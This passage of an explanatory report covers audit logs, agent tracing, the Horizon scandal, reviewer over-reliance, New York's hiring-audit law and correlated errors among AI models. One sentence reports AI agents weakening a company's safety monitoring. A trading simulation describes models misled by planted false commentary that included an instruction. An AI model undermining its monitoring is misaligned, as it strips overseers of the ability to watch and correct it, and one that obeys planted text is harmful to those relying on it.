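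To prove that the translator's record is in the log, the lender supplies the record and the neighbouring hash at each level. The auditor combines the record's hash with its neighbour, combines the result with the next neighbour, and continues to the top. If the final result equals the root, the record is in the log and nobody has changed it since the lender handed over the root. Each level halves the number of hashes, so a log of *n* records has about log₂ *n* levels, or about 20 for a million records. Twenty 32-byte hashes take up 640 bytes. The translator could run the check herself without seeing anyone else's finances.

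Hashes can't show whether an entry was true. If the lender's software recorded half the translator's income, the chain would preserve the wrong figure. Hashes also can't show whether the software logged every event, because an application that never entered the log leaves no broken link. The lender could partly solve this second problem by giving every applicant a receipt containing a hash of their application on the day they applied. Anyone with a receipt could then demand proof that the log included that application. An unrecorded phone call between a loan officer and a manager would still be missing from the log.

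### Records of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps and chooses most of them itself. Suppose a lender's agent retrieves the translator's deposit records through one company's service, checks her identity through another's, buys a credit score from an agency and then drafts the refusal. Each company logs its own part, in its own format and under its own reference number.

To join these logs, every request must carry an identifier assigned at the first request and a record of which request triggered it. Timestamps alone are not enough, because clocks on different companies' computers can show different times. The joined trail can still have gaps. If an agent takes 40 steps and each has an independent 99% chance of leaving a usable record, the chance of a complete trail is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so about a third of such decisions would have incomplete trails.

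The agent's own summary of its work can't fill this gap in the record because, like a model's written reasoning, it is generated text that may leave out the step that mattered. Separate software that sits between the agent and its tools can keep a more reliable record by copying every request and reply. The agent must not have permission to edit that record or turn the software off. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out routine instructions. ISO/IEC's draft allows for logging from outside the system but does not assume any particular location.

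### The Post Office Horizon case

British courts have dealt with cases in which an organisation treated its computer records as reliable and the people they incriminated could not check them. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu. Self-employed subpostmasters ran most branches, and when Horizon showed a shortfall at a branch, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster cover it. It also prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for offences such as theft and false accounting. In total, the Post Office and other prosecutors secured convictions against more than 900 people.

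Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales had to show that a computer was working properly before using its records as evidence. Parliament abolished this rule because it was a burden in routine cases, and courts went back to presuming that computers were reliable unless there was evidence of a fault. The subpostmasters could rarely produce such evidence, because Fujitsu and the Post Office held it.

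Fujitsu kept a detailed archive of branch transactions and protected the files with checksums to reveal any change after storage. But the Post Office often prosecuted people without retrieving the full data for their branch, and its contract with Fujitsu limited how many requests it could make each year without paying extra.

In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into branch accounts without the subpostmaster's knowledge, in some cases under the subpostmaster's own user ID. A checksum would have protected such an entry from later alteration just as well as a genuine one. Legislation in 2024 quashed hundreds of subpostmasters' convictions at once, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the legal presumption that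 computers work correctly.

Abolishing the presumption altogether would bring back the difficulty of proving that every till and phone network worked. A more limited reform would require any organisation that relies on a computer record to disclose the system's known faults. Fujitsu had a log of known errors in Horizon, and the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it in the civil case. The log covered the whole network, while a single branch's accounts could look like evidence of a dishonest subpostmaster. A provider's list of complaints from all its lenders might help the translator in the same way, even if her own file looked unremarkable.

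### How long to keep the records

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short to check a lending model, because a lender may need a year or more to learn which borrowers will repay. By then it could have deleted the logs that show what information the model had about them. Under CEN's draft, if a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the provider would have to arrange for logs to last until somebody can identify the harm and attribute it. Refusing the translator a car loan would do irreversible harm if every other lender has the same weakness, but a provider might well decide that it doesn't, since the applicant can always apply again.

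The time limit for legal claims is a more practical guide. In England it is six years for most breaches of contract, so a lender could keep the six fields in the table for that long and delete technical details, such as memory use, after a few months.

Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so systems usually store personal data separately and put only its hash in the chain. A lender can then delete an applicant's deposit records while the chain stays intact. The lender should add a long random number to the data before hashing it, and delete that number along with the data. Otherwise someone could hash every plausible amount until one matched.

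Removing names from the logs also protects privacy, but then nobody can find the translator's case when she complains. A lender can instead replace her name with a code and keep the key elsewhere. According to VDE, the international draft allows third parties access only if they have permission and can guarantee secure storage and later deletion. A small consumer group may find that guarantee hard to give.

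Storage is cheap. At 20 kilobytes each, records of 100,000 loan decisions a year take up 2 gigabytes. If an agent leaves 2 megabytes of records per decision, the total is 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. According to ISO/IEC's draft, logging also adds complexity and can slow a system down. For a lender that wants to rerun old decisions, the largest expense may be keeping version 4.2 usable for six years, because somebody has to maintain the ageing software it runs on and protect it from attack.

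## Whether people use the information to catch errors

A lender can keep every record of its decision to refuse the translator for six years without anyone noticing that the decision was a mistake. The people best placed to notice are the lender's own reviewers, the translator herself and regulators. In experiments, explanations have seldom helped reviewers catch a system's errors. Few people challenge a decision, though those who do often succeed. Regulators have ended some unlawful practices, but for two years New York City barely enforced its law on AI in hiring.

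### Reviewers who can see how a model works

In 2021 Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published experiments on whether seeing how a model works helps people notice its mistakes. Their 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a simple pricing model. They all saw the same price estimates from the model, but only some could also see its formula.

People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's output. But when the model badly overpriced an unusual flat, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at correcting the price. The researchers suspected information overload, with the formula drawing participants' attention away from the flat. In a follow-up, the disadvantage disappeared when a message pointed out what was odd about the flat.

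This complicates the case for interpretable models. A lender that accepts 400 extra errors in exchange for a readable model is counting on its reviewers to catch more errors, but in this study a readable model led people to catch fewer. The participants were ordinary internet users, however, and a loan officer or a doctor might do better.

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital clinicians in a trial published in *JAMA* in 2023. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI they were right 73% of the time. Some of the models they then saw were deliberately biased, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With a biased model, these often highlighted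 areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

| What the clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, and that improvement may have been due to chance. The explanations showed a clue to the model's bias on the screen, but most clinicians either missed it or did not know what it meant.

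### Over-reliance

Over-reliance means accepting a system's recommendation when it is wrong. An explanation can make this worse while appearing to help. Suppose a model gets 88,000 of 100,000 decisions right, and a reviewer who disagrees with it always chooses the opposite result. Without explanations, reviewers accept 80% of the right recommendations and 50% of the wrong ones. Explanations make the model more persuasive, so these figures rise to 90% and 60%:

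| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 70,400 | 79,200 |
| Errors caught | 6,000 | 4,800 |
| Correct final decisions | 76,400 | 84,000 |

A study that measured only final accuracy would make the explanations look effective, even though reviewers caught 1,200 fewer errors. In this example, the lender would have done even better by letting the model decide alone.

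In a 2025 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. When the model's answers came with explanations, participants relied more on both right and wrong answers. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Including explanations made no significant difference.

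Professional experience doesn't seem to protect against over-reliance. In a European Commission study published in 2025, 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. At the University of Washington, Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose job candidates with and without a simulated AI. Without it, people chose white and non-white candidates equally often. When the AI was severely biased towards one group, they followed it about 90% of the time.

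Training may not help much either. In another 2025 trial, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave language-model advice to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI and had learned that such models make mistakes. Half the doctors received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73%, while doctors whose advice contained no errors scored 85%. This is a large difference, though from a small trial.

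Over-reliance may come from incentives rather than laziness. If a system is right nineteen times out of twenty, a reviewer who checks every file will find nothing wrong in most of them, and a manager may see only that the reviewer is slow. The loan officer who took one minute to confirm the refusal of the translator's loan may have been doing what the lender's targets encouraged.

### When explanations do help

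Explanations are most useful when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues showed this in 2023 by asking 731 people to find the exit from a maze with an AI's help. On hard mazes, an explanation that marked the route let people check the AI's answer much faster than they could solve the maze themselves, and they accepted fewer wrong answers. On easy mazes, the explanation saved them little work and had little effect.

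Kim and colleagues similarly found that people accepted fewer wrong answers when the model supplied sources they could look up, or when its explanation contradicted itself. But contradictions help only people who read closely, and wrong answers are likely to contain fewer of them as models improve.

Changing the order of work can also help. In a 2021 study with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested several ways of making people think before they accepted advice, such as asking for their own answer first. These reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone did. But participants rated the most effective versions least favourably, so a lender that lets its staff choose the design may lose the benefit.

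A loan officer can check for some types of error more easily than others. If an explanation lists the translator's income as half the real figure, the officer can compare it with her bank statement in seconds. To check whether irregular deposits predict default, the officer would need repayment records from many freelancers, which are not in the translator's file. Explanations are therefore better at exposing a wrong fact about one person than a bad rule that affects thousands, and of the two, only the bad rule is likely to appear at every lender.

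Lenders can test how well their reviewers catch errors. Airport security systems insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. A lender could add files with known errors to its reviewers' work and count how many they catch. An audit trail would make this easy, since it already records who opened each file and what they decided.

### People who could challenge their own decision

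Rejected applicants have a stronger motive than any reviewer to look for mistakes. Companies do not have to publish how many requests for explanation they receive under the GDPR, so the best figures on how often people contest decisions come from American health insurance, where insurers must give reasons for a refusal. These figures cover all refusals, whether or not AI was involved.

According to the health policy organisation KFF, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme, which covers older and disabled Americans, wholly or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in 2023. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.7% of these refusals, and the insurers wholly or partly reversed 81.7% of those. Appeals therefore changed about 9.6% of all refusals.

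People probably appeal when their case is strong, so mistakes must have been less common among the refusals that nobody appealed. But if a quarter of those refusals were wrong, the mistakes would amount to 22% of all refusals, more than twice the share that appeals corrected. Appeals were rarer still in the insurance plans that Americans buy through the federal marketplace, where people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims.

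With help, many more people find errors. In a study published in 2012, the US Federal Trade Commission recruited 1,001 consumers and had a specialist go through their credit reports with them. About a quarter identified an error that could affect their credit score and disputed it. Roughly four in five of those disputes led to a change in the report, and 13% of all participants had their score change. However, participants were only checking facts about their own lives and did not assess whether the scoring rule was sound.

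### What New York City's hiring law requires

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring tools. Employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year and post a summary of the results on their website. They must also tell candidates in the city that they use such a tool. Candidates can ask for another selection process, but *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of employers' first months under the law, points out that employers need not offer one unless another law requires it.

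The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, and of each combination of the two. The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5, keep using the tool and still comply, though it would risk a lawsuit under other laws.

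*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules do not specify how the auditor should get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An employer can leave out data from certain periods if it discloses this. Bommasani and colleagues found that pooling data from many jobs can hide a disparity in one of them. The audit also measures only differences between groups, so it would miss a tool that wrongly rejected everyone with an irregular work history if such people were equally common in each group.

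### How employers decide whether the law covers them

According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the law covers a tool only if the employer does at least one of the following:

- relies exclusively on the tool's output
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached by other means, including a human judgment.

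Suppose two employers buy the same tool. One gives the tool's score 40% of the weight and interviews and references 30% each, so that employer needs an audit. The other weights all three equally. Because the score then doesn't outweigh any other criterion, this employer needs no audit unless it uses the score to overrule someone. A candidate rejected by both could not know why only one of them had published anything.

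For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each, as a determined job-seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and many of the documents they found turned out to be something else, such as a diversity statement.

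The low numbers do not prove that employers broke the law, because an employer without a report might use no such tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have sent notices only to applicants. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders cannot tell whether an organisation is breaking a rule because they cannot tell whether the rule applies to it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, which suggests that the law changed some behaviour.

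Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fall below that level for some group, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search. The reports also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were very small, as the rules allow.

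Employers have a financial reason not to publish bad audit results. A company that violated Local Law 144 every day for a year at the top rate of $1,500 would owe $547,500, but publishing a bad rating could give a claimant evidence for a much larger discrimination suit. Employers with the worst results therefore have the strongest reason to withhold them. A confidential filing to a regulator, or a rule that a published audit alone could not trigger liability, might reduce the problem, though the second would also weaken the legal position of the people the law was meant to protect.

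### Two complaints in two years

A December 2025 report by the New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, received only two complaints about hiring tools in that period. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline to complain about a hiring tool, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer instead, according to *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, who work for a firm that advises employers on audits under the law.

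Lost calls cannot fully explain why there were only two complaints. If real complaints had been lost at the same rate as the test calls, two complaints would imply about eight attempts in a city with millions of workers. More likely, most rejected candidates never learned that a tool had scored them, or had no reason to think the score was wrong.

The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the public posting. Nobody has fully investigated these potential violations. But a lack of information is unlikely to explain the gap, since both groups had the same published material. DLA Piper notes that the department had not used its own formal workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology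 office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence carries little weight because the department seldom looked for violations. *Null Compliance* had reported that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it had that power but rarely used it.

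The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, check that audits take place each year and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. Timko and Schmidt report that it refused to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations that doesn't rely on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

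That may be changing under Sam Levine, who became the department's commissioner around the start of 2026. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to its clients, describes a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. It advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use, but much of the activity it describes concerns prices and subscriptions. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees.

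### Public registers of government algorithms

Governments also publish registers of the algorithms they use. These could help a journalist or a claimants' group find a faulty system, but only if they are reasonably complete. The Dutch and British registers had large gaps when auditors and parliamentarians examined them.

The Netherlands opened its register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. In 2024, central government organisations told the Dutch Court of Audit that they were using or trying out 433 AI systems. Only 5% of these were in the register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, so they could not have given the public a full account of them.

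The United Kingdom made its register mandatory for central government departments in February 2024. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to a parliamentary committee that criticised the slow progress. The committee had no full count of systems to compare with those 33, so the British comparison is less exact. An official survey in 2023 had found that 37% of 87 public bodies were already using AI. Both registers have grown since. The Dutch experience suggests that the audit was more useful than the register, because a register's entries cannot show how many systems are missing.

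New York City relies on its agencies to report their own algorithmic tools (City & State, 2026). A spokesperson said the list published in March 2026 contained a record number of tools. That could mean agencies are reporting better or just using more algorithms.

### The Uber fine and other enforcement

Uber automatically suspended drivers whom its software flagged for possible fraud or whose customer ratings were too low, and it permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. On 21 August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 for this, according to *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, a case summary by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators.

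The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the GDPR's restrictions on solely automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about those decisions. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French regulator CNIL, refers to a complete absence of human involvement. Uber disputes this, and a spokesperson told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. But the European Data Protection Board records that the violations have stopped, so drivers have benefited whatever happens to the fine.

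The penalty was also large enough for other companies to notice. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* puts it at about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover, a little under half the legal maximum. A company fined Local Law 144's top penalty every day would take about 1,800 years to reach the same amount.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Each driver knew that Uber had cut off their account and income. The group could see that this had happened to many drivers, and the regulator could demand records from Uber that no driver could have obtained. But the process was slow. The group complained in 2020 about a practice dating back to 2018, so some drivers waited eight years for a decision. The fine would go to the state rather than to the drivers.

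In July 2025 the attorney general of Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had failed to test its AI underwriting for discriminatory effects and had given some rejected applicants inaccurate reasons for the decision.

Both cases concerned a single company. The Uber drivers could find one another because they all worked through the same app, and could all complain about the same defendant. The translator was refused by competing lenders, each with its own customers and complaints department, so an investigation of any one of them would start with a single unhappy applicant.

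## Why separate AI systems make the same mistakes

If all the lenders that refused the translator had bought from one supplier, some of them could switch to another. Whether that would help her depends on why their systems share a weakness. There are five main causes, and a new supplier reliably removes few of them:

| Shared cause | Example | Does changing supplier remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Forty lenders use the same scoring model | Yes, unless the new supplier has built on the same model |
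| One vendor | A company builds each lender its own model, always in the same way | Mostly |
| Training data | Rival suppliers all learned from loans to salaried employees | Only if the new supplier's data lack the same gap |
| Convergence | Rival suppliers' best models arrive at the same wrong answer | No |
| False input | A credit agency sends every lender the same wrong figure | No |

Some applicants are also hard to judge, so even systems with nothing in common would often get them wrong. This makes it difficult to measure how much of a joint failure comes from anything the systems share.

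### Failing together more often than chance

Toups and colleagues measured joint failure in commercial AI systems between 2020 and 2022. Companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon sold these systems for three tasks: recognising spoken commands, reading emotions from faces, and telling positive reviews from negative ones. The researchers compared three systems on each of eleven datasets. They counted how often all three were wrong and compared this with the independence baseline, the rate expected if each system erred independently. Multiplying the three error rates gives the baseline:

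| Dataset | Error rates of the three systems | Independence baseline | All three wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Faces (RAFDB) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% |
| Reviews (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |

Joint failure exceeded the baseline on all eleven datasets, and competition between the companies did little to reduce it. Cases that both rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors a system could have corrected, but only about 10% of those it did correct when it improved. On the WAIMAI reviews, Amazon's system corrected 78 errors that both rivals shared, but it made new errors on 78 other reviews that both rivals had wrong.

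These systems are old, and none of the tasks was a decision about a loan or a job. Toups and colleagues also couldn't test why the systems failed together, because the companies disclosed so little about how they built the systems.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

A lender might try to protect itself by buying several systems and averaging their scores. Let s² be the variance of one system's error, which measures how widely the error spreads around its mean. Let r be the average correlation between the systems' errors, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together. With N systems:

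variance of the average error = s²(1 − r)/N + s²r

The variance of the sum of N errors contains N terms of s², one for each system, and N(N − 1) terms of s²r, one for each ordered pair of systems. Averaging the errors divides this variance by N², which gives the formula. The first part shrinks as the lender adds systems, but the second part, s²r, doesn't contain N, so it stays the same however many systems the lender buys.

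Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured both parts for language models acting as traders. They gave seven models 64 invented market situations and recorded how much each model wanted to buy or sell. They then set aside the trading that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value. What remained had a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Putting these figures into the formula gives:

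| Number of models | Variance at the measured correlation | Variance if the models were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0210 | 0.0210 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 7 | 0.0116 | 0.0030 |
| 100 | 0.0101 | 0.0002 |

Going from seven models to 100 hardly helps. Some of the remaining trading may be a sensible reaction to, say, a recent price trend, but whatever part is wrong pushes all the models in the same direction.

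The translator has a slightly different problem, since nobody averages her lenders' scores. She needs just one of them to be right. For two systems with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the chance that both are wrong is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + r√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

This formula comes from *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026). Gorbett and Shaham work at Capital One, an American bank. If two lenders each wrongly refuse 12% of creditworthy applicants, both would refuse 1.4% of creditworthy applicants if their errors were independent, and 5.2% if the errors had a correlation of 0.36.

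### One model or one vendor

Lenders that share a scoring model also share its errors. A lender can avoid these errors by using a different model, but it may struggle to tell which models are really different. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that a model from Google and one from a company called Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of those. The researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

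*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) lists what AI systems can have in common, though it covers software security rather than lending. Two vendors will have different training procedures and testing habits, but they may have started from the same base model and have probably trained on much of the same public data. A lender that wants a different model therefore has to ask what the supplier built it from.

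Gorbett and colleagues tested how much using models from different families reduces shared errors. They used simple classifiers to infer, from the internal activity of 15 open-weight models in five families, whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models treated as true fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second kind of classifier, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

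The formula shows how this can happen. Suppose one of the two lenders changes supplier, and the correlation falls from 0.36 to 0.26. If the new model also wrongly refuses 12% of good applicants, the share refused by both lenders falls from 5.2% to 4.2%. If it wrongly refuses 18%, the share rises to 5.4% despite the lower correlation, so more good applicants would be unable to borrow from either lender.

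### Shared training data

Bommasani's 2022 experiments are the best-known test of whether shared components make systems fail the same people. They found a fairly reliable effect from sharing training data, but later papers often cite them as evidence that building on a shared model has this effect. Ross and colleagues, for instance, describe them as demonstrating that shared model families produce homogeneous outcomes.

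One set of experiments used records of 1,000 German loan contracts and a large American census survey. Researchers trained a separate model for each of several predictions, such as whether someone had a job or health insurance. In one version, all the models learned from the same people's records, while in the other, each learned from a different sample from the same source. Models with shared records generally failed the same individuals more often, though not in every comparison. Error rates were almost identical in the two versions, so testing each model's accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

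The effect was also much weaker for racial groups than for individuals. An audit that compares groups, like the one New York City requires for hiring tools, could therefore miss most of the effect.

The second set of experiments tested foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The team trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The models trained from scratch were the most likely to fail on the same people, although the team had expected more shared failures among systems built on the same foundation model. Among models that shared a foundation model, failures overlapped more when the team left it unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained the whole model. Tests on text gave a similar ordering but did not include models trained from scratch.

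Bommasani suggests that data may explain this result too. The models trained from scratch learned only from the celebrity photographs, so they could all pick up the same quirks of that collection. The foundation model had already learned from a much larger and more varied set of images. The team did not test this explanation directly, but if it is right, a shared foundation model may do less harm than a small shared dataset.

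A new supplier helps only if its training data contain what the old supplier's data lacked. Two suppliers could train on entirely separate loan records and still have the same gap, because no lender has repayment records for the people it refused.

### Better models, more similar mistakes

The evidence so far suggests that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, although one might expect more variety once the easy errors disappear. Kim and colleagues compared answers from more than 350 language models. They looked only at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong, so that models wouldn't count as similar just because both were right, and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer. On one public leaderboard, HELM, the two matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, run by Hugging Face,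 they matched 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

Models agreed more often on wrong answers when they came from the same company or when both were more accurate. On HELM, a shared company added about 2 percentage points of agreement, while having two models one standard deviation more accurate than average added about 13. On Hugging Face, a shared company added about 7 points and greater accuracy added about 5.

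Ross and colleagues found the same pattern in trading. Among their seven models, pairs with higher scores on general tests of ability behaved more alike, while sharing a provider made no significant difference. The seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent measurements would be.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions about world events, and reports an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure overstates the models' similarity because Spiro calculates each error by subtracting the actual outcome, which is the same for all three. Three forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors. But all three models did give "yes" too high a probability on average.

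A model's confidence may not reveal the errors it shares with other models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined 46 difficult science questions and found that GPT-4.1 and several Claude models gave some of the same wrong answers with high confidence. The sample was small and exploratory, and some questions may have been faulty.

Nobody has established why capable models make similar mistakes. They learn from overlapping data, and stronger models may be better at finding the same patterns in it. Developers also train them on people's judgements of which answers are best, and this may push them towards similar responses. Most of the models in these studies are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. But if the trend has continued, a lender that switches to its supplier's most capable competitor could end up with a model whose errors are more like everyone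 else's.

Using a variety of models still helps a great deal compared with everyone using one. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that used language models to rank the same CVs for the same job, with each interviewing its top quarter. When all the employers used the same model, 75% of applicants got no interview anywhere. When they used models picked at random, the figure was about 20%. With independent rankings, it would have been 0.3% (0.75²⁰). Some of the rejected applicants were surely unsuited to the job, so the 20% measures systemic rejection, not error.

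### Shared false inputs

Even models with otherwise unrelated errors will make the same mistakes if they all receive the same false information. Ross and colleagues separate what traders have in common into the effects of their model family and of their surroundings. Suppose the model family accounts for 30% of the variance, shared surroundings for 20%, and the individual trader for 50%. The correlation is then 0.5 between two traders from the same family and 0.2 between two from different families. Adding more families can't bring it below 0.2.

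One simulation tested what shared misinformation could do in a market for a single asset. The asset's true value started at 100, jumped to 120 and later fell to 90. Language models traded alongside simple programs that bought and sold at random. When the commentary the models read was harmless, they all reached the same correct view, and they kept the price closer to the true value than the random traders did.

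The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary each round, claiming that the displayed estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. In markets with only language models, the average pricing error rose to five to seven times its level with random traders alone. Every trade had pushed the price in the right direction when the commentary was harmless. The share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the highest general ability scores of the three.

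The simulation shows how such a failure could happen but doesn't estimate how likely it is. The simulated market had one asset and only one model family at a time, and the researchers ran each condition three times. Real traders read different news, and some profit by betting against a mistaken crowd. The false commentary also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so the models may partly have been following that instruction.

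Lending has a simpler version of the same problem. If a credit agency records a missed payment by mistake, the error will count against the translator at every lender that buys her file, whichever model the lender uses. Of the five causes, she is most likely to discover this one herself.

### When the case itself is hard

Software engineers encountered this problem long before language models existed. Ghanem describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared 27 programs that people had written independently from one specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Eckhardt and Lee had already proposed that programs fail together because some inputs are difficult for everyone.

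Suppose two unconnected systems each misjudge 10% of easy cases and 50% of hard ones, and half of all cases are hard. Each system's overall error rate is 30%, so the independence baseline for both being wrong is 9%. But they are both wrong on 1% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, which averages 13%. The extra four percentage points come entirely from the mix of easy and hard cases.

Toups and colleagues found signs in medicine that AI models fail together partly because some cases are hard. They compared two AI models and two dermatologists on 656 images of skin lesions, and the dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did. On images that both dermatologists judged correctly, the models failed together about as often as the baseline predicts. But difficulty did not explain everything. The models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected on the darkest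 skin and slightly less often than expected on the lightest, while the dermatologists showed no such difference.

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the measurements. It reanalyses the same two leaderboards as the study by Kim and colleagues, which Garg also worked on. It uses a method from educational testing that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty, then looks for agreement that these can't explain. Once the method allowed for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations turned slightly negative.

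The paper explains that this method can miss shared errors because it infers which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, it classes the questions they miss as hard and finds nothing unusual. The more alike the models are, the harder it is to detect their similarity by comparing them only with each other. When the researchers tested OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, even though they probably share designs and training data. Correlation appeared only as the researchers added models from other companies.

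The result for HELM is therefore ambiguous, because its models may be largely independent or too similar for anyone to tell. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has a wider range of models, the researchers found two clusters that corresponded more closely to who built the models than to what the models were good at. They conclude that some shared failure on that leaderboard is real.

The same statistical problem could arise with the translator. If every lender's model misjudges freelancers, this method would classify them as hard cases and report no shared failure. Yet a loan officer who read her signed contracts might find her easy to assess. Her case is hard partly because of the information the models use, which lenders can change. Toups and colleagues also point out that a person whom every system fails suffers the same harm whatever the cause.

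### How a better algorithm can make employers worse off

Using the same algorithm can harm organisations as well as the people they judge. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the organisations can end up worse off even if the algorithm is more accurate than what they used before and nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each can rank the candidates using its own recruiter or an algorithm available to both. The recruiters make independent errors, while the algorithm is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked remaining candidate on its list.

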